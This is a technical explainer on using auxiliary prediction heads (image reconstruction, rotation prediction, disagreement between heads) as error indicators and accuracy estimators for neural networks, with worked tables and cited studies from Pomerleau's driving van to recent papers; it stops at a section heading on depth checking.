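# Using auxiliary prediction heads as error indicators for a model's main output

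## What an auxiliary head is and how it can signal an error

An auxiliary head is an extra output on a neural network, computed from the same internal features as the main output, which is the one people use. Researchers usually add one because the extra task improves training or because they want the second prediction for its own sake. It can also signal errors. If the auxiliary output contradicts the main output, or fails in a way that a program can check, the main output for that input may be wrong. This idea dates back to at least 1992, when a van in Pittsburgh used it to set its speed.

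In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a small network to sort colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, into ten classes of animal and vehicle. A long stack of layers, called the backbone, turns each photograph into 512 numbers, called features. The last layer, called a head, computes ten different weighted sums of the features, one per class. The class with the highest sum is the network's main output. The network has about 11.2 million adjustable weights, and all but about five thousand of them are in the backbone.

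An auxiliary head is another small layer attached to the same 512 numbers and trained to predict something else, such as whether the photograph is upside down. It adds almost no computation when the model runs, because the backbone has already computed those features. Since both heads depend on the same features, a photograph for which the backbone produces poor features may make both predictions wrong.

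Gogulapati could count the classifier's mistakes, 708 in 10,000 test photographs, because every test photograph had a label. Photographs classified in use have no labels, so an engineer cannot measure the main output's error directly and has to rely on an error indicator instead. This is a score, computed without the right answer, that should be higher when the main output is wrong.

### Three kinds of indicator

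**Measured auxiliary error.** A system can measure an auxiliary head's error when it knows the right answer to the auxiliary task, even if it doesn't know the right answer to the main one. For example, the system can turn some photographs upside down and have the head predict which ones were turned. It can score each prediction immediately, and a wrong one casts doubt on the main output too. The check is only as good as the coupling, the statistical dependence between errors in the auxiliary output and errors in the main one. The head can be right about a photograph's orientation when the main output is wrong.

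A **learned error head** is a small set of layers trained on a record of the main output's past mistakes. It can often flag answers that are probably wrong without first working out the right ones. *Gaokerena* (2026), on a family of small Persian medical language models, describes a head that takes attention maps and word probabilities from a frozen language model, meaning one whose weights are no longer changed by training. For each factual claim in the generated text, the head predicts whether the claim is supported or fabricated. A learned error head is limited by its training record, because on new kinds of tasks the main model can make mistakes that the record doesn't cover.

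An auxiliary head can signal an error by disagreeing with the main output. Suppose a photograph classifier has an auxiliary head that predicts "animal" or "vehicle". If the main output is "cat" and the auxiliary head predicts "vehicle", at least one of them is wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which. This check needs neither a known answer nor a record of mistakes at run time. But it misses errors when a shared fault makes both predictions wrong and consistent with each other.

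### Two jobs, and how to grade an indicator at each

A clinic that runs a skin-lesion classifier first wants to know whether the classifier works at all on pictures from the clinic's own cameras. It then wants to know which of each day's pictures the classifier got wrong, so that a doctor can look at them again. An error indicator can be good at one of these tasks and useless at the other.

A score for flagging single outputs needs to rank wrong outputs above right ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that the score carries no information about correctness, as *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*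 (2026) explains for X-ray classifiers. Gogulapati's 708 wrong and 9,292 right answers make about 6.6 million wrong-right pairs. The simplest score, one minus the probability that the classifier gives to its top answer, was higher for the wrong answer in 92.3% of those pairs, an AUROC of 0.923. This score needs no auxiliary head, so it is the baseline that any auxiliary head has to beat.

Estimating accuracy over a batch requires calibrated probabilities, not just a good ranking. Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. If a classifier gives a probability of 90% to each of a thousand answers and about 900 are correct, it is well calibrated on them. A clinic with a calibrated classifier could average the stated probabilities over its unlabelled pictures to get the expected accuracy.

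In practice, modern networks output probabilities that are too high. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) therefore rescales them on labelled images from the original source before averaging. It uses a separate correction for each class, because networks trained on imbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. On real-world classification tasks, this cut the estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods. Disagreement can also be used to estimate performance on a batch. The method in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) blends the classifier's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model, then measures how closely the classifier agrees with the blend, which replaces the missing labels.

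Confidence scores can estimate a classifier's accuracy on a batch well but rank its individual predictions poorly, or the reverse. If every confidence in Gogulapati's classifier were replaced with 0.93, the average would almost exactly match the true accuracy of 92.92%, but the AUROC would be 0.5 because every photograph would get the same score. If every confidence were instead halved, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but the batch estimate would be far too low. Less artificial changes can also affect calibration and ranking differently. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), the two moved in opposite directions on the same held-out predictions.

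Many main outputs are quantities, such as a steering angle, so the size of an error matters as well as whether there is one. For these outputs, researchers often use the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. People's heights in centimetres have a correlation of 1 with their heights in inches, and should have a correlation near 0 with the last digits of their phone numbers.

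None of these grades determines how well an alarm will work. *SRP* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) trained an error head on the frozen features of several simulated driving networks to warn of collisions and other serious failures in the next two seconds. On a network named DriveTransformer, the error head reached an AUROC of 0.833, while a score based on how much recent driving plans and controls had changed reached 0.715. That score is a loose measure of disagreement, because traffic moves and two different plans can both be right. *SRP* then fixed the alarm thresholds in advance on other routes, as a real system would have to, and on this network the disagreement score did better. It warned of 60% of the failures and the error head warned of 44%, with false alarms on roughly one frame in twenty for both.

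### Pomerleau's driving network

Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN network steered a van from camera images. It drove well on the kind of road it had trained on but badly elsewhere, and it gave no warning when the type of road changed. *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (Pomerleau, 1992) added a second output that reconstructs the camera image from the network's internal features, and used how closely the reconstruction resembles the original to judge how far to trust the steering.

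The network was tiny by present standards. The camera image was reduced to 30 rows of 32 pixels, which gave the network 960 input units. Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), describes a next layer of four hidden units, each connected to every pixel. Those four units supplied all of the backbone's features. The steering head had a row of 30 units representing directions from sharp left to sharp right. The auxiliary head had another 960 units, one for each pixel, and was trained to reproduce the input image. A person drove the van for about three minutes over a quarter to half a mile of road. From several hundred images of that drive, the network learned to copy the driver's steering and reproduce the image at the same time.

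This is measured auxiliary error in a pure form, because the right answer to the auxiliary task is the input, and the input is always available. To score the match between the actual image I and the reconstruction R, Pomerleau used the Pearson correlation across pixels:

ρ(I, R) = [mean(I × R) − mean(I) × mean(R)] / [sd(I) × sd(R)]

Here I × R is the pixel-by-pixel product of the two images, and sd is the standard deviation. The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no correlation. Making a reconstruction slightly too dark or too low in contrast overall doesn't change its correlation with the original, but it would increase a sum of pixel differences, and this can happen even on familiar road.

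Pomerleau tested a network trained for one-lane driving on a quarter-mile route that began on a one-lane path and ended on a two-lane street. At each point, he measured the steering error as the difference in curvature between the network's turn and a person's. This steering error had a correlation of 0.92 with the reconstruction error.

That correlation is striking for one short drive, but the route probably raised it. The drive began on familiar road, then passed through an intersection and onto a type of street that was absent from the network's training data, so both errors were likely to be low early and high late. That contrast alone can raise a correlation. The result is weaker evidence that the reconstruction error could identify the moments when the output was bad within a stretch of ordinary one-lane road, which is necessary for flagging a single output.

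Pomerleau still used the signal to control the van's speed, driving faster when the reconstruction was good and slower when it was poor. The navigation software treated a sudden jump in reconstruction error near a mapped intersection as a sign that the van had arrived there, and corrected its position on a rough map. When several networks ran side by side, each trained on one kind of road, the system steered with whichever was reconstructing its input best. This let the van drive on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. The reconstruction error also showed when none of the networks was fit for the road ahead, whereas older ways of combining networks could only rank them against each other.

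Pomerleau's thesis also tested an error indicator that needed no auxiliary head. The steering output normally formed a single smooth hill of activity across its 30 units, but at a fork the hill split in two, so the output's distance from the nearest ideal hill could serve as an error score. For the same network, this distance had a correlation of 0.90 with steering error, compared with 0.92 for the reconstruction, so the auxiliary head was only slightly better by this measure. Its main benefit was to show where the input was unusual. When part of the right-hand lane marking was missing from an artificial road image, the steering output looked entirely normal, but the reconstruction filled in the gap. Comparing the reconstruction with the input showed exactly where the marking was missing, which could indicate an exit ramp.

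Tests on much larger networks have since produced the same near-tie, or a worse result for the auxiliary indicator. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained error predictors on the internal features of two driving systems, one that maps lanes and one that plans the car's path, and reached AUROCs of 0.780 and 0.868. Predictors that used only what was visible from outside did better, reaching 0.825 with the predicted lanes alone and 0.924 with the planned path, the driving command and the car's own motion. Adding the internal features to these predictors brought no clear gain. In Gogulapati's single training run, mixing a measure of distance in feature space into the confidence scores made the ranking worse, 0.881 against 0.923. A high AUROC is therefore not enough to justify an auxiliary indicator, which must also add something to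 the scores that the main output already provides.

Pomerleau attributed the method's success to the network's limited capacity. A handful of hidden units, trained on a narrow range of roads, cannot encode an arbitrary image. They mainly encode features that recur in training, such as road edges and lane markings, so the network reconstructs images of anything else poorly. This explains how the method detects unfamiliar images, but those are not always the ones a network gets wrong. An earlier variant in the thesis had no trained reconstruction head and rebuilt the image by running the hidden units' activity backwards through their input weights. Its correlation with steering error was only 0.76, and it signalled an error on a left turn sharper than most in training, even though the network steered correctly.

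The opposite failure, a low error on an unfamiliar input, is worse for safety, and limited capacity does not rule it out. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) studied networks trained only to reproduce their input through a narrow layer. If the training points all lie on a diagonal line, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), one hidden unit can store each point's position along the line, and the network reproduces every point exactly. It will also reproduce (1000, 1000) exactly, though no training point was near it. Bouman and Heskes proved that for linear networks, perfectly reconstructed outliers exist at any distance from the data. Their experiments found similar behaviour in nonlinear networks, on both image and tabular data. A network with a narrow layer can therefore detect inputs that break the pattern in the training data but miss inputs that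 follow the pattern far beyond the training range.

Pomerleau had a different worry. Reconstruction forces the hidden units to encode everything in the image, whether or not it matters for steering, and with so few units this could crowd out the information steering needs. His tests showed no such harm. If it did appear, he proposed giving each head its own hidden units, though the reconstruction error might then no longer predict the steering error. Later work on driving separated the two tasks completely. SelfOracle, a monitor introduced in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), reconstructs the camera image with a separate network. As *MarMot* (2023) describes the method, that network trains on the same images as the driving network, and its reconstruction error is used as a proxy for the driving network's uncertainty. The score uses nothing computed inside the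 driving network, so a good driving network and a bad one trained on the same images would get identical warnings on the same road.

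## Why errors in two heads coincide, and when sharing helps or hurts

An auxiliary head on the driving network's backbone can share faults with the steering output, unlike SelfOracle's separate network. If mud on the camera spoils the features, every head that uses them is likely to perform worse, so a mistake in one head is a reason to suspect the others. This common-cause argument for auxiliary heads covers only mistakes that reach the main output through the shared features.

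### Damage to shared features and mistakes inside one head

In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged features shared by two heads on a frozen, general-purpose vision backbone. One head classified the objects in a photograph, and the other marked which pixels belonged to each object, a task called segmentation. The researchers altered the photographs slightly to disturb the backbone's features as much as possible, without regard to either head. Classification accuracy fell from 96.3% to 0.1%, and the segmentation score fell from 81.4 to 11.6 out of 100. When they targeted the segmentation head instead, the segmentation score fell to 9.2, but classification accuracy fell only to 40.6%.

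Ordinary changes can also hurt both heads. Turning the photographs upside down lowered classification to 87.9% and segmentation to 61.0, while removing the colour affected neither by more than 0.1 points. But these figures are averages over many photographs, so after a mild change the two heads could still be failing on different ones. When almost every classification is wrong, nearly all of the segmentation errors must occur on misclassified photographs.

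Whether two heads fail together depends partly on how each one uses the features. Suppose damage adds 3 to one of the 512 features in Gogulapati's classifier. This shifts the sum by 6 in a head that gives the feature a weight of 2, but has no effect on a head that gives it a weight of 0. Damage is a shared cause of error only if it changes features that matter to both heads.

Some mistakes start in a head, even when the features are good. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, tried to separate these from mistakes that start in the backbone. They learned a map from a classifier's features to those of CLIP, a separate model trained on captioned images. If CLIP's labelling method could recover the right class from the mapped features, they judged the features good and attributed the mistake to the head. They attributed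 61 of 145 misclassifications to the backbone and 84 to the head.

To test the method, they scrambled a few weights in a known part of the network. When they scrambled weights in the backbone, the method traced 4,271 errors to the backbone and 405 to the head. When they scrambled weights in the head, it traced 101 errors to the backbone and 4,571 to the head. The method did worse when they scrambled only one late block of the backbone, wrongly attributing 3,064 of 4,247 errors to the head. The true share of head errors in the original classifier may therefore be lower than 84 in 145. When an error does start in the main head, an auxiliary head on the same backbone receives no damaged features that could reveal it.

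A main head can also rely on the wrong features. Bird classifiers may learn to use the background because most of the waterbirds in their training photographs are on water. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that retraining only the last layer on balanced data corrected this reliance better than retraining more of the network. The backbone had already computed usable features, so an auxiliary head could have been correct while the main head misclassified a waterbird on land.

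Wrong labels can also cause errors that only the main head learns. If the people who labelled a set of skin photographs mistook a harmless kind of mole for cancer, the main head learns their mistake, but a head trained to detect upside-down photographs does not. The auxiliary task can cause errors of its own. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used a head that predicts how far a photograph has been rotated. They noticed that even people often can't tell the rotation of an aeroplane photographed against the sky, so the auxiliary head may be wrong on such a photograph even when the features are good. Many of their aeroplane images also had black margins on two sides, which gave the rotation away, so the head could be right even if the features of the aeroplane were poor.

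### What an auxiliary error reveals about the main output

A table of joint errors shows how much these separate causes matter. Suppose the main output is wrong on 10% of inputs and the auxiliary output on 20%. If the errors are independent, both outputs are wrong on 10% × 20% = 2% of inputs. If damaged features often cause both errors, both might be wrong on 6%.

| Share of inputs | Independent errors | Coupled errors |
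|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 2% | 6% |
| Only main wrong | 8% | 4% |
| Only auxiliary wrong | 18% | 14% |
| Both right | 72% | 76% |
| **Main error rate after an auxiliary error** | 2/20 = 10% | 6/20 = 30% |
| **Main error rate otherwise** | 8/80 = 10% | 4/80 = 5% |

If the two heads' errors are independent, auxiliary errors don't help predict main errors, because the main output is wrong 10% of the time whether the auxiliary head is right or wrong. If the errors are coupled so that a main error is six times as likely when the auxiliary head is wrong as when it is right, flagging every auxiliary error would catch 60% of the main errors, with an AUROC of 0.72, but 70% of the flags would be false alarms.

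The phi coefficient summarises such a table in one number. It is the Pearson correlation between two lists in which 1 stands for an error and 0 for a right answer:

φ = [P(both wrong) − P(main wrong) × P(auxiliary wrong)] / √[p(1 − p) q(1 − q)]

Here p and q are the two error rates. The independent errors give φ = 0, and the coupled ones give (0.06 − 0.02)/0.12 = 0.33. Because the error rates differ, φ can't reach 1. Even if every main error came with an auxiliary error, φ would be only 0.67 and half of the alarms would be false. An auxiliary task that is much harder than the main one therefore makes a poor alarm, even when the two heads' errors are strongly coupled.

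Few researchers measure phi, since doing so requires correct answers to both tasks on the same inputs. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSTEM*, measured it for a model that interprets electron-microscope images of crystals. On 3,904 images, they compared the model's errors in predicting electrical conductivity with its errors in reconstructing a map of the electric field, and found a phi of 0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.015 to 0.044). In the table above, a phi of 0.014 would mean a main error rate of 10.8% when the auxiliary output is wrong and 9.8% otherwise, a difference too small to be useful as an alarm.

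UniSTEM isn't a clean test of the common-cause argument, because its two outputs come from largely separate sets of weights linked by shared attention layers. Two small heads on one backbone share much more. Sun and colleagues' classifier was closer to that arrangement. About 20% of its test images had a rotation loss above a chosen threshold, and these included most of the images the main head got wrong. Sun and colleagues gave no exact count, but the result is at least consistent with the coupled column.

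The choice of task also matters. *See Yourself in Others* (2021) trained a failure detector for street scenes and found that it improved when it received the outputs of other tasks as well as the main one. Predictions of which way each surface faces helped it detect errors in estimated distance more than errors in segmentation. This makes sense because surface direction and distance both describe the scene's geometry.

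### Why sharing weakens disagreement

Coupling has the opposite effect when disagreement is the error indicator. If two heads answer the same yes/no question and both are wrong, they agree, so disagreement catches the main head's error only when the auxiliary head is right.

| Share of inputs | Independent errors | Coupled errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, so they agree | 1% | 6% |
| Only main wrong | 9% | 4% |
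| Only auxiliary wrong | 9% | 4% |
| Both right | 81% | 86% |
| **Main errors caught by disagreement** | 9/10 = 90% | 4/10 = 40% |
| **Disagreements in which main is wrong** | 9/18 = 50% | 4/8 = 50% |

The coupled heads disagree less than half as often as the independent heads, and they miss most of the main-head errors that independent heads would have caught. Precision, the share of alarms where the main head is wrong, is 50% in both columns, because exactly one head is wrong in each disagreement and the two heads have equal error rates. Checking precision alone would therefore not reveal that the alarm had become much less sensitive. With more than two possible answers, heads that are both wrong can still disagree, so the loss of sensitivity may be smaller.

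An engineer comparing two predictors' answers therefore wants the predictors to have as little in common as possible. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared image models trained by different methods and found that their errors became less correlated as the methods diverged. Separate networks take more computation to run than two heads on one backbone, but they may be more accurate. In one experiment in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019), a network shared by four tasks had a 10.69% worse total loss than four separate networks, each allowed as much computation as the shared one.

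Adding more heads to the same backbone doesn't solve the problem. *Odds Law* (2026) considers n voters whose errors have a pairwise correlation of γ. Their share of wrong votes varies as much as that of n/[1 + (n − 1)γ] independent voters. The coupled heads in the table have γ = (0.06 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.56, so five of them are equivalent to about 1.6 independent heads, and adding more can't raise that number above 1.8. Majority voting among such heads can still approach perfect accuracy if each is right more than half the time in every circumstance. But if some circumstance makes most of them wrong together, adding heads makes the majority more consistently wrong in that circumstance.

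When heads predict quantities, sharing parameters can make their disagreement too small but still useful. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a learned simulator of a four-legged robot in which five heads on one backbone predict the robot's next state. All five heads share 89% of the parameters that each prediction depends on. One step ahead, the average error was 8.3 times the spread of the five predictions, although it should have been slightly smaller than the spread.

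Singh also trained five complete models separately. At 100 steps ahead, their ratio of error to spread was half that of five heads on a shared backbone. Sharing may not explain all of this difference, because the separate models had 3.5 times as many parameters, and a comparison at equal size was too small to be conclusive. The shared heads' spread still had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.90 with the error over forecasts of up to 100 steps. Their disagreement could therefore help identify the robot simulator's less reliable forecasts, but not the size of the errors.

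Errors tend to grow as a forecast runs further ahead, so even a step counter would correlate somewhat with them. Singh found that the heads' spread ranked the errors better than a step counter did. Many reported correlations lack this comparison.

### How pooling creates a link that no single condition has

A hypothetical camera network works in clear weather and in fog. In clear weather, the main output is wrong 5% of the time and the auxiliary output 10%. In fog, the rates are 40% and 50%. Within each kind of weather, the two outputs' errors are independent. The last column of this table shows the results of testing the network on equal numbers of clear and foggy images without separating them by weather.

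| | Clear | Fog | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main wrong | 5% | 40% | 22.5% |
| Auxiliary wrong | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Both wrong | 0.5% | 20% | 10.25% |
| **Main error rate after an auxiliary error** | 5% | 40% | 34% |
| **Main error rate otherwise** | 5% | 40% | 17.5% |

The main output is wrong 40% of the time in fog and 5% of the time in clear weather, whether or not the auxiliary head is wrong. In the pooled data, an auxiliary error seems to double the risk of a main error only because it is evidence of fog, where 25 of every 30 auxiliary errors happen.

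The differences between conditions determine the size of the effect. If the errors were independent, both outputs would be wrong on 22.5% × 30% = 6.75% of the pooled images, but both are wrong on 10.25%. For any pooled data, this excess is the average covariance of the errors within conditions plus the covariance of the two error rates across conditions. Here the first term is zero. In each condition, the main and auxiliary error rates differ from their averages by 17.5 and 20 points, in the same direction, so the second term is 17.5% × 20% = 3.5%, which accounts for the whole 3.5-point excess.

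Software engineers met this problem much earlier, when they ran several versions of a program side by side in the hope that the versions wouldn't share bugs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models how often such versions fail together when the chance of failure varies from input to input. In this model, even versions written independently fail together more often than their average failure rates suggest, because they all tend to fail on the hard inputs.

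A pooled link can still be useful. If the auxiliary error rate over a day's images rises from 10% to 50%, fog has probably arrived and the main output has become much less accurate. This helps to judge the whole batch, but not to find which outputs in it are wrong. If a weather report is available, the auxiliary head adds nothing. Flagging every foggy image would catch 89% of the main errors, and the main output would be wrong on 40% of the flagged images. Flagging every image with an auxiliary error would catch only 46%, and the main output would be wrong on 34% of those images.

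Pooling familiar and unfamiliar road probably raised Pomerleau's 0.92 correlation too. Computing the joint error table separately for each condition avoids this. Pooling can also hide a real link. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) discusses Simpson's paradox, in which an association within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. An auxiliary head that predicts whether a car's headlights are on might do best at night, when the main output does worst. Its errors could then look unrelated to the main output's errors overall, even if the two coincided within the day data and within the night data.

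Correlations between group averages are even less informative about single inputs. Kong and colleagues compared the failure rates of UniSTEM's tasks across microscope settings and found correlations as strong as −0.85 and 0.80. The first came from eight groups of images and the second from four, and neither remained significant after a correction for the 15 pairs of tasks tested. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026) made a comparison across models instead. It ranked 64 backbones by how well they segmented trees and by how well they estimated distance, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.89. This is a good reason to use one backbone for both tasks, but it doesn't show that the two heads fail on the same photographs, because a better backbone could make both kinds of error rarer without making them coincide.

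### What aligned gradients guarantee

Test-time training, a method from Sun and colleagues, uses an auxiliary head to correct the backbone it shares with the main head. When a new photograph arrives, the system rotates it by a known angle, has the auxiliary head predict that angle, and adjusts the backbone to improve the prediction. The main head then classifies the photograph. Sun and colleagues proved a theorem that gives a condition under which this adjustment also improves the main output.

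Each head has a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the network's parameters increases the loss fastest. If the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses point in similar directions, a small enough gradient step on the auxiliary loss also lowers the main loss.

Sun and colleagues first show this in a toy model. A matrix A turns the input x into features Ax, the main head predicts v·Ax and the auxiliary head predicts w·Ax, where v and w are lists of weights. Let r and s be the amounts by which the main and auxiliary predictions fall short of the right answers. With half the squared error as the loss, the inner product of the two gradients with respect to A is

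r × s × (v·w) × (x·x).

It is positive if both predictions are wrong in the same direction and the heads weight the features similarly, so that v·w > 0. (It is also positive if both of these conditions are reversed.)

The theorem extends this to other models. Write L for the main loss on one input, M for the auxiliary loss and θ for the parameters. The assumptions are:

- L is differentiable and convex in θ, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.
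- L is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved.
- Neither gradient is ever longer than G.

If, for some positive ε,

⟨∇L(θ), ∇M(θ)⟩ > ε,

then one step θ′ = θ − η∇M(θ), with η = ε/(βG²), guarantees that L(θ′) < L(θ).

The proof is short. Smoothness limits how far the loss can rise above its straight-line approximation:

L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) − η⟨∇L, ∇M⟩ + (β/2)η²‖∇M‖².

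The middle term lowers the bound by more than ηε, which equals ε²/(βG²). The last term raises it by at most ηε/2, so the main loss falls by more than ε²/(2βG²). Sun and colleagues first find the best step size, then use convexity to show that the fixed step also works. Substituting the fixed step directly, as here, avoids assuming convexity, which does not hold for the losses of real neural networks. However, a network may still be so far from smooth that the guaranteed step is tiny.

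Sun and colleagues also tested the idea on a real network, using 75 sets of corrupted photographs that covered 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. The average inner product of the gradients had a correlation of 0.93 with the reduction in test error when the system reset the backbone before adjusting it to each photograph, and 0.89 when it kept the adjustments from one photograph to the next. Both correlations were between averages over whole test sets, so the pooling problem applies here too. Stronger corruption may produce both larger gradients and more errors to repair.

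The theorem implies little about whether errors coincide. If the gradients' inner product exceeds ε, neither gradient can be zero, so in the toy model neither prediction is exactly right. But the auxiliary error can be too small to notice. If the main prediction is 10 too low, the auxiliary one is 0.01 too low, and v·w and x·x are both 1, the inner product is 0.1. The gradients are aligned, but an alarm based on the auxiliary error would not trigger.

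Errors can also coincide perfectly without any alignment. Suppose a damaged input makes the toy backbone output only zeros, so both heads predict 0 and both are badly wrong. The auxiliary error is an excellent indicator of the main error here. But if v·w = 0, the inner product is 0 too, and adjusting the backbone to fix the auxiliary prediction leaves the main one exactly as wrong as before.

An engineer can check the theorem's condition on labelled data but not on a new photograph, because the main gradient depends on the right answer, which is unknown for a new photograph. Even on labelled data, the gradients may not be strongly aligned. Kong and colleagues compared the gradient for finding missing atoms with the gradients for three other tasks that used the same weights. At four of five points in training, the cosines of the angles between them lay between −0.08 and 0.09, so the gradients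 were almost at right angles.

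## Scoring an auxiliary task whose right answer is known

Pomerleau's van could use its reconstruction error directly, because deciding when to slow down takes only a rough idea of when the steering is unreliable. A clinic that wants to know how accurate its skin-lesion classifier is on this month's pictures needs a percentage, and it can't simply use the auxiliary head's accuracy. A network that gets 80% of rotations right might classify 60% of the same pictures correctly, or 90%. Engineers therefore fit a conversion from auxiliary accuracy to classification accuracy, using data on which they can measure both.

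The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an auxiliary task whose right answer will be available in use without any human labelling.
2. Train the main head and the auxiliary head on one backbone.
3. Make many degraded copies of a labelled test set, for example by blurring it, darkening it or adding noise. The labels stay valid, because a blurred dog is still a dog.
4. Measure both heads' accuracy on every copy, and fit a line or curve that predicts main accuracy from auxiliary accuracy.
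5. On new, unlabelled data, measure the auxiliary accuracy and read the estimated main accuracy off the line.

The degraded copies come from *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020), which used them with a different score, the statistical distance between a test set and the training data. That score requires the training data but no auxiliary head.

### Estimating accuracy from rotated photographs

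Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, followed these steps with a head that predicts how far a photograph has been turned. They trained it together with the classification head by minimising the sum of two losses:

L = L_class(x) + ¼ [L_rot(x, 0°) + L_rot(x, 90°) + L_rot(x, 180°) + L_rot(x, 270°)]

Here x is a photograph, and each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that a head assigns to the right answer. A head that assigns the right answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that assigns it 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. Training updates the backbone using both losses and each head using only its own loss.

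At test time the system rotates each photograph to all four orientations, so 10,000 photographs yield 40,000 rotation questions with known answers. The answers are correct only if the original photographs are upright, since a photograph taken sideways gets four wrong labels.

For the degraded copies, Deng and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. They took 75 corrupted versions of its test set, as Sun and colleagues had, and made 425 more by applying three randomly chosen changes, such as sharpening or altering the brightness. They made another 500 sets from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, using 12 classes of object. They also made 1,000 sets of handwritten digits by pasting the digits onto different photographic backgrounds.

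Classification accuracy had a correlation with rotation accuracy of 0.977 across the CIFAR-10 sets and 0.883 across the COCO sets. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight line accounts for about 95% of the variation in classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78% on COCO. The relationship also held with more classes (0.91 to 0.95 with 100 classes, about 0.92 with 200) and on five backbones. Because each data point is a whole test set, these correlations support estimates for a batch, but not for single photographs.

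The fitted line also applies only to the network it was fitted on. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, the VGG11 network got 91.3% of rotations and 92.5% of classifications right, while ResNet44 got 88.8% of rotations and 93.7% of classifications right. Choosing between them by rotation accuracy would therefore have meant picking the worse classifier.

The harder test uses images that are not degraded copies of the originals. The next table compares the rotation estimates with two simple rules that need no auxiliary head. One rule counts a prediction as right if its top probability is above 0.9. The other counts it as right if the entropy of the probabilities is below 0.3, on a scale from 0 (all the probability on one class) to 1 (evenly spread). The networks tested on the two digit sets were trained on handwritten digits, and those tested on the last three sets were trained on COCO objects.

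| Test set | True accuracy | Rotation estimate | Top probability above 0.9 | Entropy below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 23.1% | 24.8% | 22.1% | 40.4% |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 65.5% | 53.1% | 30.4% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photographs) | 88.2% | 91.9% | 86.9% | 93.8% |
| Caltech objects | 92.6% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 92.5% |
| Pascal objects | 86.4% | 89.3% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
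| ImageNet objects | 87.8% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 88.5% |

The rotation estimates for the three object sets are within about three points of the truth. The estimate for USPS is 12 points too low. The estimate for CIFAR-10.1 is less than four points too high, but that error is large relative to the actual drop in accuracy. The same kind of network scored 94.8% on the original CIFAR-10 test set, so its accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while the estimate shows a fall of only 2.9.

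Simple thresholds sometimes did better than rotation. On CIFAR-10.1, three of the four that Deng and colleagues tried came closer. The entropy rule in the table was almost exact on the three object sets, but it was off by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10.1 and by more than 17 points on both sets of digits. Without labels, an engineer couldn't have known where to trust it. Rotation was more dependable across the six sets, though not the most accurate on most of them.

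The regression's errors also varied when Deng and colleagues edited the object photographs in ways that were not in its training data. After they cut out patches and reduced the number of colour levels, the estimate was off by 0.01 points on Caltech and by 6.35 on Pascal. The training copies need to contain changes like those in the images the classifier will be used on. More copies of the kinds already in use would probably not have helped much, since the estimates had settled by about 200 sets.

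### Choosing the task

Besides labels that need no annotation, Deng and colleagues wanted a task that needs little change to the network and doesn't make the classifier worse. Rotation met both conditions on CIFAR-10, where adding the head changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points on any of three backbones. A jigsaw task, in which the head predicts how the pieces of a photograph were shuffled, had almost as strong a correlation with classification accuracy (0.95 to 0.96) but lowered the classifier's accuracy by about two points. Predicting a photograph's colours from a grey version was worse still. It removed colour from the backbone's input, and the classifier's training became unstable.

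Those checks used test photographs similar to the training ones. Boonlia, Dam and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning for Out-of-Distribution Task via Auxiliary Classifier*, compared classifiers with and without a rotation head on shifted data and found larger changes. Accuracy rose from 60.9% to 64.8% on USPS and from 83.3% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10.1, but fell from 22.3% to 19.7% on SVHN. The direction of the change on any one dataset is uncertain, because there were no repeated runs to show how much these figures vary by chance. Still, adding a head and training everything together produces a different classifier, which engineers should also compare with the old one on shifted data.

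The task must also have an answer that a good network can find. A rotation head can only guess which of four ways a plain ball has been turned, so it is right about a quarter of the time. The same is true of Sun and colleagues' aeroplanes against the sky. This matters most when the mix of objects changes. If the head is right on 90% of other photographs and balls go from none of the batch to a fifth of it, rotation accuracy falls from 90% to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 25% = 77%. The estimated classification accuracy falls too, even if the classifier recognises every ball.

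### Checking depth with a laser scanner

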